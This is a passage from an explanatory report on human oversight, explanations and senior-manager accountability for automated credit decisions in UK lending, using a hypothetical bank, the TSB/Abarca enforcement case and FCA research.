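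In the process they describe, the bank's software combines its own data with a credit bureau's score and shows the front-desk adviser a green, yellow or red light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means refusal. If the light is yellow, the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who can consider additional facts and decide largely independently of the software. In unusual cases, staff can bypass the system and process an application by hand.

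One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software had no suitable field for it and treated him as having no income. Another banker recalled a mortgage for parents on parental leave, which went ahead only because a colleague suggested handling it manually.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. One adviser complained of colleagues who refuse a business because another company in its sector once defaulted. A researcher heard a bank's representative say that the bank would reject a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. An applicant would find such a rejection very hard to challenge.

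Züger and colleagues list conditions that affect how much a reviewer contributes, including having enough freedom to reassess the case and understanding the system. Many employees did not understand it. Some called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the institute behind the study, warns that such confusion can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

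Rewards and fear of blame also affect reviewers' decisions. An analyst whose bonus depends on the amount lent will probably take more risks than one whom the bank judges on accurate forecasts. An analyst whose career could suffer from a single bad loan may follow the software even when she thinks it is wrong, because nobody will blame her for agreeing with it. The legal tests of meaningful involvement barely cover pay, so Maya could pass every test and still make poor decisions if Tarn paid her for each card she approved.

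The study did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were better than the software's. Most of the bankers valued human experience highly, but their jobs depend on it. Züger and colleagues recommend comparing full automation with partial human oversight on measures beyond default rates.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt algorithms that should not be in use, and that when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

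Green wrote about governments, but a bank could do the same. Suppose Tarn's validators find that a new model refuses too many creditworthy women. Fixing it would delay the launch by six months, so the head of lending launches it now and tells the regulator that underwriters will review borderline cases. Maya and her colleagues have no special information about the bias. Based on the Joint Research Centre's evidence, they would probably not correct it even in the cases they review, and no one would review the rest.

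Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's first criticism is too broad for lending. People do improve some credit decisions, and the conditions that help them are fairly well known. Defenders can also point out that a token reviewer like Daniel already does not count under European and British law. But the legal test is mainly whether a reviewer could change the result. The rules do not require lenders to show that their reviewers make decisions more accurate or less biased.

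A stronger reply is that the experiments tested how well people judge risk, while an appeal can involve correcting a false record. Ruth only needs to see that the default is not the nurse's; she does not need to predict the nurse's behaviour better than the model does. Nothing in these studies suggests that people are bad at this. Green's argument is much more persuasive against using reviewers to make up for a faulty model than against letting people contest mistakes.

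Green would still allow people to take part in some decisions, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before it goes ahead. A bank could adopt the evidence requirement without waiting for a new law.

Tarn could do this by randomly sending half of its referred card applications to underwriters and letting the model decide the rest. If 4.5% of the customers the model approved would default, Tarn would need about 6,000 approved customers in each group to have a good chance of noticing if underwriters reduced that to 3.5%. If half of the 300 daily referrals led to a card, it could recruit both groups in about 80 working days, but would then have to wait 18 to 24 months for the results.

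That trial would still not show how many good applicants Tarn refuses. To find out, Tarn would have to approve a random sample of people it would normally turn down. At a PD of 10%, 1,000 such cards would cost about £76,000 in expected losses, and around 100 customers would have a default on their records. Tarn could reduce the harm by offering lower limits and choosing only people just above the 8% cut-off, where the model's estimates give the weakest case for refusal.

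## Can explanations help people find a wrong decision?

A trial like that would take Tarn about two years. An explanation could expose a wrong refusal within a day if it cites information that the applicant or a reviewer knows is false. Appeals depend on explanations exposing errors in this way, and so does the FCA's view that senior managers must understand their firms' AI. Experiments suggest that explanations help people spot false records much more than they help them spot faults in a model's logic.

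### How a scorecard produces reasons

Suppose Tarn uses a points scorecard for personal loans, with a cut-off of 540, and a bus driver applies.

| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 600 | 600 |
| Income | +15 | 615 |
| Missed payments | −60 | 555 |
| Card balances close to their limits | −35 | 520 |

The system refuses the driver because his score is 20 points too low. Software produces the reasons by sorting the deductions by size and matching the largest to standard phrases, known as reason codes. The driver's letter would list missed payments first and card balances second.

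If the credit bureau recorded the missed payments in error, his correct score is 580 and Tarn should have approved the loan. He doesn't need to understand the scorecard to suspect this, because he knows he has never missed a payment. Without the deduction for card balances he would have scored 555, which is also enough, so another way to get the loan is to pay down his cards. He would not learn this from a letter that gave only the main reason.

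Even on a scorecard, the order of the reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the average applicant gains 40 points for income, loses 10 for missed payments and loses 20 for card balances. Compared with that applicant, the driver is 50 points worse on missed payments, 25 worse on income and 15 worse on card balances. Income is now his second reason, although his score is the same. Both lists are correct, but they would lead him to do different things.

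### Shapley values

A machine learning model has no fixed number of points for a missed payment, because the effect can depend on the applicant's other data. The most common way to explain such models uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's PD and a typical one. The contribution of input i is:

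φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every possible set S of inputs other than i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, n is the number of inputs in the model, and v(S) is the model's average PD when only the inputs in S are known. In effect, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in PD when input i is added.

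Suppose a model has only two inputs, and an applicant has missed a payment and recently moved house.

| Known about the applicant | PD |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 4% |
| Missed payment only | 6% |
| House move only | 5% |
| Both facts | 12% |

The missed payment adds two percentage points if it comes first and seven if it comes after the house move, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5. The house move adds one point if it comes first and six if it comes second, so its value is 3.5. The two values add up to the eight-point rise from 4% to 12%.

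These values can mislead someone who is looking for a mistake. Suppose the bureau recorded the house move in error. The applicant might subtract 3.5 from 12, get a PD of 8.5% and conclude that Tarn would have refused her anyway. But without the house move, the model would have given her a PD of 6%, and her file would have gone to Maya. To find out what a correction would change, someone has to correct the data and run the model again.

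### Why explanation methods disagree

A model with 300 inputs needs 300 values, so the software cannot test an input's effect by leaving it blank. It has to substitute a value, and Shapley methods differ in how they choose one. Some use a fixed value, such as zero or the average. Others draw values at random from past applicants, or only from those who resemble the current applicant.

Suppose Tarn's model uses the monthly repayment but not the loan amount. If the software draws from all past applicants, it gives the loan amount a contribution of zero. If it draws only from similar applicants, it gives the loan amount part of the repayment's contribution, because the loan amount helps predict the repayment. If the two always rose and fell together, each would get half. The second result might help the applicant, since a smaller loan would mean a smaller repayment, but it would mislead a validator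 who wanted to know what the model uses.

With 300 inputs, the number of possible sets of inputs has 91 digits, so software has to estimate Shapley values from a sample of those sets. Two runs of the same method can therefore give slightly different values.

In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two Bank of England employees, tested how often popular explanation methods identify the right inputs. They created artificial data with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, so they knew how much each input mattered. They trained four types of model and applied four explanation methods, including SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. They repeated the test 500 times.

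The methods ranked the inputs almost perfectly when the inputs were unrelated to each other. When they were mildly correlated, as they usually are in credit data, the typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

This test may be slightly unfair to the methods. If two inputs carry similar information, a model can rely on the less important one and still predict well, so a ranking that looks wrong may describe the model correctly. But a manager who read that ranking as a list of what causes people to default would be mistaken.

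Shapley values can also give sensible results. In an earlier Bank of England staff paper, which the consultancy Finadium summarised, they identified the loan-to-value ratio and the interest rate as key drivers of mortgage defaults, as economists would expect. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the method can reveal a fault experts don't expect.

### The FCA's experiment with consumers

The FCA tested whether explanations help ordinary people challenge a credit decision. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online. They planned to have 2,215 people in each of four groups (FCA, *Annex. Credit where credit is due*, 2025).

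Participants imagined themselves as five credit card applicants in turn. For each one they read a profile and a message from the lender, then accepted or challenged the decision, and they earned money for correct answers. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm used a debt collection record that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
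- It relied only on debt collection records, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11% of the available credit.
- It took no account of an income of £280,000.

The groups saw different explanations. The first saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second saw only the inputs the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third also saw the sources and averages for these inputs, and the fourth saw all of this plus the exact rule behind the decision.

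| Share of participants | All available data | Inputs used | Inputs used, with sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct over five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the missing income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

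More than nine in ten people in every group spotted the false record. They did much worse when the algorithm had used correct data badly. The more they learned about its logic, the more often they accepted its mistakes and the more confident they felt. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether it was a good rule.

In the group that saw all the data, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so its members were not just more suspicious. But this refusal was easy to judge because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and had used 96% of her credit limit.

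The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The two faults in logic are also debatable. The researchers called those refusals wrong because their own predictions differed from the algorithm's, but a cautious lender might reasonably refuse a high earner whom debt collectors had recently pursued.

The result for false records is easier to apply. In the earlier example, Tarn wrongly refuses 40 people each week because of errors in their files, and only four of them appeal. If every refusal letter named the record responsible, and people noticed errors as often as they did in the experiment, about 37 would realise that something was wrong. The real number would be lower because applicants, unlike the participants in the experiment, aren't paid to read carefully, and some of those who noticed an error still wouldn't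 complain.

### What the law entitles a refused applicant to know

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025, the CJEU decided how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK had reason to be suspicious because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

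The CJEU held that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A general description of credit scoring is therefore not enough, and neither is a complicated formula. The court accepted that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

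Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA did when OQ asked about its inputs and weights. A company that objects must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead entitles people to an explanation when a lender turns them down, and AI has made that explanation harder to produce, according to Datta in *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons, which they usually do in a letter called an adverse action notice. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Congress put the requirement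 for specific reasons in the Act itself, so regulators cannot abolish it by changing Regulation B or withdrawing guidance on AI.

The American duty is broader in that it applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The right in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerns automated decisions, and the applicant has to ask for the information. But an American notice can be brief. The bus driver's might just list missed payments and high card balances. A European lender might have to tell him which records it used, how they affected his score and that he would have scored 580 without the missed payments.

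The most useful information for the nurse is the date and amount of the default and the name of the creditor that reported it. She can compare these with her own history, and Ruth can check them with the bureau. A notice that mentioned only a "recent default" would give her little help in proving the mistake. The FCA's experiment also suggests that a list of the data the model used about her would help her more than an explanation of its general principles.

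### Explanations for reviewers

Maya and Ruth know more about lending than the participants in the FCA's experiment, but research on reviewers raises similar doubts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley methods with no explanation. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases about credit, fraud and other risks. None of the methods reliably made decisions more accurate, though the results do not rule out a modest gain or loss. With three of the methods, the odds that a reviewer would report greater confidence were about 50% higher. Greater confidence could make a reviewer like Maya less likely to ask the applicant another question.

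*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) also found that lists of influential inputs did not improve accuracy in a simulated loan task with 288 members of the public. In an exploratory analysis, explanations of what would have to change for a different result looked more promising. However, participants found them harder to understand, and they may have confused some people when the AI was right.

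Reviewers may also barely read the explanations they are given. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants spent surprisingly little time on them. At one minute per case, Daniel would have little time to read an explanation even if he wanted to.

The field experiment by Wang and colleagues is the best evidence that explanations can help, because it took place in a real lending business. Lu told ASU News that showing loan evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but did make their overrides more selective and more effective. These evaluators could compare the reasons with a real application and notice when the two did not match, much as the FCA's participants did when they spotted the false record.

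Financial incentives can discourage people from looking at explanations. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real loans of $10,000. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or participants could not see borrowers' demographic details.

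Tarn could respond by showing the explanation on Maya's screen automatically. It could also place the stated reason beside the original record and highlight any mismatch, such as a default reported at an address where the applicant never lived. Maya could then check a specific fact instead of having to interpret a chart.

### Explaining a decision and understanding a model

Ruth needs to know why the model refused one person. The chief risk officer mainly needs to know how the model behaves across many people, and she can't learn that by reading individual explanations. In the bureau case, all 40 letters in a week would give a recent default as the reason. This would accurately describe the model's calculation but wouldn't reveal that the bureau was matching records to the wrong people.

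Explanations of individual decisions can also fail to reveal bias. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower limits on the Apple Card than men with similar finances, although sex was not an input to the model. Cickovic and Serafino use the case to illustrate a result that these methods struggle to explain. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. Settling the question required comparing men and women with similar finances, because reading a list of inputs for each customer would not have been enough.

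Cickovic and Serafino suggest varying a model's inputs in a structured way and examining how its output changes. Tarn could take the 400 card applications it refuses in a day, delete the most recent default from each file and run the model again. If 40 of the refusals turned into referrals or approvals, the chief risk officer would know that one refusal in ten depended on a single record, and she could send those cases to Maya. Her staff could also raise every applicant's income by 10% and look for anyone whose PD went up. She could see that such a result needed an explanation without following the model's mathematics.

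These tests need care because inputs are related. If an analyst doubles the loan amount but leaves the monthly repayment unchanged, the model scores an application that could not exist, and the result means little. The analyst should change both. A default may also affect several inputs, such as the number of defaults, the total owed and the time since the last one, and the analyst has to change all of them to show what a correction would do.

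The chief risk officer also has to know whether Tarn's letters are accurate, since Ruth and the applicants rely on them. Her staff could take 200 refusal letters, remove the item given as the main reason from each applicant's data and see how far the PD falls. If removing a different item lowers the PD further in 50 cases, a quarter of the letters may lead people to check the wrong record.

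## What a senior manager must understand and do

Tests like these would show Tarn's chief risk officer how its model behaves, but she also needs to know what a regulator would expect of her if the model failed anyway. The PRA's 2023 decision to fine Carlos Abarca, a former executive of the bank TSB, shows this in detail. The case concerned an ordinary IT project and depended on how much Abarca trusted a supplier.

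### TSB's failed migration

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's IT systems, which it had the option to do until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015 and wanted to move TSB's customers onto a British version of its own platform by the end of 2017.

Abarca knew the technology well, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). He had run SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary in Spain, before he became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. At TSB he was accountable for IT, the design and management of the migration, and the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB hired SABIS to design, build, test and run the new platform. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no contracts.

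TSB moved a few services ahead of the rest, including its mobile app and cash machines, and these had repeated problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery was too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer reported to the board a concern that TSB still did not understand the risks in SABIS's services. By February 2018 SABIS had not finished its system for managing its own suppliers.

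On 5 April 2018, just over two weeks before the main migration, SABIS confirmed to Abarca in writing that the platform was ready. It had not finished all the tests but said it was "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It had asked its four most critical suppliers for confirmations only the day before, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, when TSB's board was meeting to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

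The board received a 972-page memo on whether to go ahead, but SABIS's letter was not in it. Abarca covered SABIS's readiness in one paragraph, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data moved across successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking and branch systems failed, and the bank had no practical way to switch back. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the PRA and FCA fined TSB £48.65 million, as reported in Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023).

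The PRA fined Abarca the following April for breaking the senior managers' conduct rule on reasonable steps. It set the fine at 15% of his £777,357 income for the 2017–18 tax year, or £116,600, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. That left him £81,620 to pay, about five and a half weeks' income. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

### What Abarca should have questioned

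The PRA objected that SABIS's letter was partly a statement of "good intention or expectations" and not a record of completed work. Its criticisms suggest several questions that Abarca could have asked before he vouched for the letter:

- Which tests had SABIS not finished, and what were the results when it finished them on 17 April?
- Had SABIS examined its suppliers' confirmations or only collected them?
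- Why should TSB expect SABIS to run the whole platform well when it had struggled with a few services?
- Would the board still want to go ahead if it read the letter and its caveats?

Abarca didn't need to read code to ask these questions. TSB's outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports, executives had to complete a long checklist backed by evidence, and Abarca had played a leading part in postponing the migration from November 2017. But he accepted weak evidence about the most important supplier, and the other procedures did not make up for it.

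### How lawyers apply the case to AI

Addleshaw Goddard note that the regulators decided most of their enforcement cases before AI became common, but still think the cases on IT systems show part of what a senior manager must do. In their reading, the manager has to consider what an AI tool is for, what it depends on, how the firm prepared and tested it, who approved it and how well it works in practice.

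Taylor Wessing's *Ex CIO fined for bank IT migration failures* (2023) reports that the PRA asked whether Abarca's conduct fell within a "range of reasonable responses". Two competent executives could therefore make different choices and both meet the standard. For example, one head of lending might test a new model on 10,000 past applications, while another might test it on 3,000 and launch it with lower credit limits.

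In its case against TSB itself, the PRA found that the bank had relied too heavily on SABIS because the two belonged to the same parent company. A British lender could easily make the same mistake with a credit model from its parent's data science team, which it may trust more and check less than an outside supplier.

There is less direct evidence on AI, and the case closest to Tarn's situation is the short-term lender that David Geale described to MPs. Macfarlanes reported in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and the law firm expected more fines within two years. The number of investigations does not show what standard the regulators will apply to a credit model. Lawyers quoted by Law360 expect enforcement action over AI, which may settle some of these questions.

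### The minimum a manager needs to know

The Abarca case suggests that a senior manager should know what a model is for, where it becomes unreliable, how it is likely to fail and what would limit the damage. This is an inference from one IT case, and the regulators have not published such a list for credit models. The table gives examples of answers Tarn's head of lending might hear from her staff.

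| Subject | A useful answer | An answer she should question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "It decides on cards of up to £5,000 for people living in Britain." | "It assesses credit risk." |
| Limits | "We had data on only 400 people with less than a year of credit history, so we refer them." | "The validators passed it." |
| Ways it can fail | "If the bureau leaves out an address, the PD rises by four points." | "The supplier hasn't reported any faults." |
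| Controls | "The analyst on duty can return us to the scorecard in two hours. We practised in May." | "We could switch it off if we had to." |

A senior manager needs enough statistics to recognise a poor answer, though she does not need to calculate a Shapley value. Suppose a supplier tells her its model is 97% accurate. If 3% of Tarn's card customers default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is also 97% accurate. If she cannot see the problem with that figure, she will have trouble challenging the supplier's other claims.

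How much a senior manager needs to know depends partly on her job. The PRA compared Abarca with a reasonable chief information officer, and it would presumably expect more technical knowledge from a head of model risk than from a head of lending. This partly answers HCR Law's question about how deeply managers must understand their AI tools. The Abarca case suggests that most executives need a general grasp of the tools and the ability to tell good evidence from bad.

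### Whether hindsight sets the standard

A more worrying reading of the case is that the PRA punished Abarca because TSB's migration went badly. If it had gone smoothly, the PRA would probably not have investigated him. Before a launch, a supplier can only say what it expects to happen, and other executives have probably accepted similar letters. The technical problems came largely from faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but its criticism was about the assurance he accepted, not a particular fault that a better question would have exposed.

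The PRA's best reply is that the evidence against Abarca existed before the migration. He knew about the early failures and the unfinished tests, so he could have seen on 17 April that the letter was weak. Hindsight could still affect how an investigator weighs that evidence, because a warning among hundreds of reassuring pages is easier to notice once the system has failed. Abarca settled, so no tribunal considered the point.

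Enforcement also depends on luck, even if regulators judge each case fairly. Suppose 100 managers accept a letter like SABIS's and five of their launches go wrong. Regulators are likely to investigate those five. The other 95 managers were just as careless, but they and their colleagues may conclude that such letters are good enough. A manager therefore can't judge what is reasonable by what other firms have done without being investigated.

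A senior manager can partly protect herself by writing down what she knew, what she asked and why she went ahead, before anyone knows the result. The record would help her if her reasons were good, and writing it might reveal that they weren't.

### Two managers and the same fault

Suppose Tarn buys a machine learning model to decide card applications. The model checks whether applicants appear on the electoral register at their address. The credit bureau then starts adding Welsh place names to addresses in Wales. The model can no longer match these addresses to the register, so it treats many applicants there as unregistered and raises their PDs.

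Tarn receives about 100 card applications a day from Wales and normally refuses 20 of them automatically. It now refuses 50. Across the whole country, refusals rise only from 400 to 430, which could pass for normal variation on a single day.

In one version of the story, Helen is head of lending. In the other, Martin has the job.

| | Helen | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Signed a paper that listed the model's uses, data sources and known weaknesses | Signed after the supplier wrote that it was "confident" in the model |
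| Challenge | Recorded the validators' concern about address data and her response | Kept no record of any objections |
| Limits | Set a maximum number of daily refusals for each region | Set one for the whole country |
| Alerts | An analyst gets a warning if refusals in Wales pass 35 in a day | Staff review national totals every month |
| Shutdown | Staff have practised moving one region back to the old scorecard | The contract allows Tarn to stop using the model, but nobody has tried |
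| Time to respond | Two days | Nine weeks |
| People wrongly refused | 60 | 1,350 |

Helen's alert goes off on Monday evening, whereas Martin learns about the fault from a newspaper. On Tuesday an analyst finds the cause, and Helen moves applications from Wales back to the scorecard, which does not use the electoral register. Tarn then writes to the 60 people it wrongly refused and offers each a new decision.

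Helen would probably be safe under the reasonable steps standard, judging by the FCA's guidance and the Abarca case. The FCA might struggle to prove that Tarn had broken any rule, because the bank found the fault and corrected it within days. If it did prove a breach, Helen could show that she had considered this kind of failure and prepared for it.

Martin would be in a much weaker position. In its letter to him, the supplier, like SABIS, expressed confidence without saying what it had tested. He needed only to expect that a bureau might someday change its data, which is an ordinary event, and to ask how Tarn would notice, so arguing that nobody could have predicted a problem with Welsh place names would be a weak defence. He would have a better one if he had asked the supplier directly about address data and received a false answer.

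Helen's paperwork would not protect her if nobody acted on it. Suppose the alert went to an analyst who was on leave, and no one read it for three weeks. Tarn would wrongly refuse 450 people, and Helen's approval paper would show that she had known about the danger. The FCA would ask whether she had checked that someone was always available to respond to alerts.

She might also have a good defence for a fault that her alerts missed. If the bureau's change had affected only people living on boats, perhaps two applicants a week, the regional figures would not have shown it. Even a competent manager cannot set an alert for every small group, but she can make sure that Ruth's team reports repeated appeals on the same grounds.

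### What suppliers and experts can take on

The PRA wrote in the Abarca case that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". They can still delegate most of the work. The PRA criticised Abarca because neither he nor his team obtained enough assurance, which implies that he could have had his staff question SABIS. He would then have had to decide whether the answers were good enough to put before the board.

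A manager can reasonably rely on an expert who reports facts. Suppose Tarn's supplier writes that it ran 20,000 of the bank's past applications through its model on 12 May, that 140 produced unexpected results, and that 90 of those had incomplete addresses. Helen can ask to see the 140 cases and find out what happened to the other 50. She could not make these checks if the supplier wrote only that it was confident in its model.

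Suppliers often refuse to reveal how their models work, but Tarn can still test a model from the outside. Its analysts could take 1,000 past applications, change the format of the addresses, send both versions through the model and compare the PDs. Any difference would reveal the Welsh problem before launch. The analysts would only find it if they thought to test addresses, so Helen should also ask the supplier which inputs have the most influence.

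A written contract is not enough either. Abarca could point to contracts between SABIS and its suppliers that met the outsourcing rules, but the PRA said a bank's actual oversight had to match what the contract intended. Tarn's supplier might depend on a credit bureau, a cloud company and the developer of a language model. Helen would need to know how the supplier checks on these firms and which of them could stop or distort Tarn's decisions.

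If a supplier won't allow tests or give notice of changes, the senior manager can still choose how much to rely on its model. She might use it only to recommend decisions to Maya, or only for cards with a £500 limit. If neither is practical, she may have to turn the model down, even if a competitor has already bought it.

The law is less settled on whether a manager is liable for her staff's failings. Macfarlanes note that the PRA penalised Abarca for assurance he gave the board himself, and say it would be interesting to see whether a future case held a manager liable for failings by her staff. Suppose a validator at Tarn hid a bad test result from the chief risk officer. The officer would have a good defence if she normally read the full results and asked about gaps, but a weaker one if she had told her staff that she wanted only good news before the launch.

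### Models that change every week

In January 2026, as he was starting his review for the FCA, Sheldon Mills asked what reasonable steps would look like when a model "updates weekly", contains parts the manager does not control or behaves differently as soon as new data arrives (Mills, 2026, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*). He left the question open, but said regulators had built their frameworks for systems that changed only occasionally, and that harm can now spread in hours rather than months.

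Suppose a supplier updates Tarn's model every week and a full independent validation takes six weeks. The supplier would have updated the model six times by the time the validators finished. Tarn also couldn't judge each version by its loan defaults, because those appear far too late.

Helen could instead approve the limits within which the model may change. She might require each new version to score the same 5,000 past applications before launch. If fewer than 1% of the decisions changed and no region's refusal rate rose by more than two percentage points, the update could go ahead automatically. Otherwise a validator would have to approve it.

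This rule can miss small changes that add up. If each update changed 0.8% of decisions, every update would pass, but after a year the model might decide as many as 42% of applications differently from the version Helen first approved. Tarn should therefore also compare each update with the last version its validators fully tested, and order a new validation when the total difference exceeds, say, 5%.

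According to Freshfields, the final Mills Review similarly pointed to a need to shift from validating models at launch towards monitoring them live for drift, declining performance and unusual results. Live monitoring would suit a model whose parts change outside the bank's control, but someone still has to decide in advance which results would mean stopping the model. Tarn could also ask the supplier to freeze each version for three months. It would miss some improvements but have time to test the model properly, which might be worthwhile for a lender whose customers and products change slowly.

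### AI agents

AI agents raise the same problem of speed, because they can take many actions before a manager sees any results. Jessica Rusu of the FCA told Reuters in December 2025 that agents bring new risks mainly because they can do things "at pace" (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA's statement of 24 November 2026 says that responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm builds an agent or buys one. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work, both in real time and under stress. This expectation is close to what the Abarca case implies about IT systems, and it does not require executives to know the code.

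Suppose Tarn uses an agent to confirm the incomes of the 300 card applicants it refers each day. The agent misreads weekly pay as monthly pay, so some applicants appear to earn less than a quarter of their real income. It finishes all 300 files in ten minutes, before Maya has read one. A weekly report would reach Helen after the agent had processed 1,500 applications.

Helen could require the agent to stop after every 20 files until someone had checked a few of them. She could also let it record an income but not refuse an applicant or send an offer. On a normal day the agent would stop 15 times. If a competitor withdrew its card and Tarn's applications tripled, it would stop 45 times, and tired staff might approve files without checking them or turn the pauses off. Because the control may fail when the agent is doing the most work, Helen should test it on a day like that.

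Customers will have agents too. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. A customer might approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). If the nurse asked her agent to compare credit cards and it applied to Tarn for one, the bank might approve a debt she had never agreed to. Helen would need a way to confirm the nurse's consent before Tarn opened the account.

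Some technology companies may also need the FCA's authorisation, for example if their agents act as credit brokers. An authorised broker would normally have senior managers of its own under the SMCR, so a regulator could pursue those managers if the agent misled the nurse about the card. Tarn's managers would still have to answer for the bank's decision to lend to her.

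## Should responsibility rest on a named person, the board or the firm?

Helen and Martin answer personally for Tarn's model because they work in Britain. If Tarn also lent money abroad, the same fault could cost an executive her bonus in Sydney, bring questions for the whole board in Singapore and lead to a payment by the company in Boston. These differences between countries give some evidence about which arrangement protects borrowers.

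The bureau fault is a useful test of where responsibility should rest. Tarn refused 40 people a week for 26 weeks because of other people's defaults, and each executive involved knew only part of what was happening.

### Countries that name individuals

| | Australia | Ireland | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | Financial Accountability Regime | Senior Executive Accountability Regime | Manager-in-Charge rules | Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct |
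| Start | March 2024 for banks | July 2024 | 2017 | September 2021 |
| Lenders covered | Banks | Banks | Securities firms that lend to investors | Banks and finance companies |
| Standard | Reasonable steps to prevent listed harms | Reasonable steps to prevent a breach by the firm | The regulator's existing conduct code | Five broad outcomes |
| Personal penalty | Disqualification and loss of deferred bonus | Fine of up to €1 million, disqualification | Fine, suspension or ban under existing law | None of its own |

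Australia's regime covers "accountable persons", the law's term for directors and senior executives of banks, insurers and pension funds. It replaced a regime for banks alone that began in 2018, according to APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)*. APRA, which supervises the financial safety of these firms, runs the regime jointly with ASIC, which regulates their conduct.

Australia's accountable persons, much like Britain's senior managers, must act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence. *FAR Lessons from UK Enforcement* (2025) compares the two lists of duties. An important difference is that a British manager must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control, whereas an Australian accountable person must take reasonable steps to prevent particular outcomes, such as damage to the firm's financial soundness or a serious breach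 of certain laws, including consumer credit law.

Refusing 40 good customers a week would not threaten Tarn's soundness. A regulator in Sydney would therefore have to argue that the bank had seriously broken one of the listed laws, for example by breaching its duty as a licensed lender to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. The regulator would have a much easier case against an executive whose model approved thousands of bad loans.

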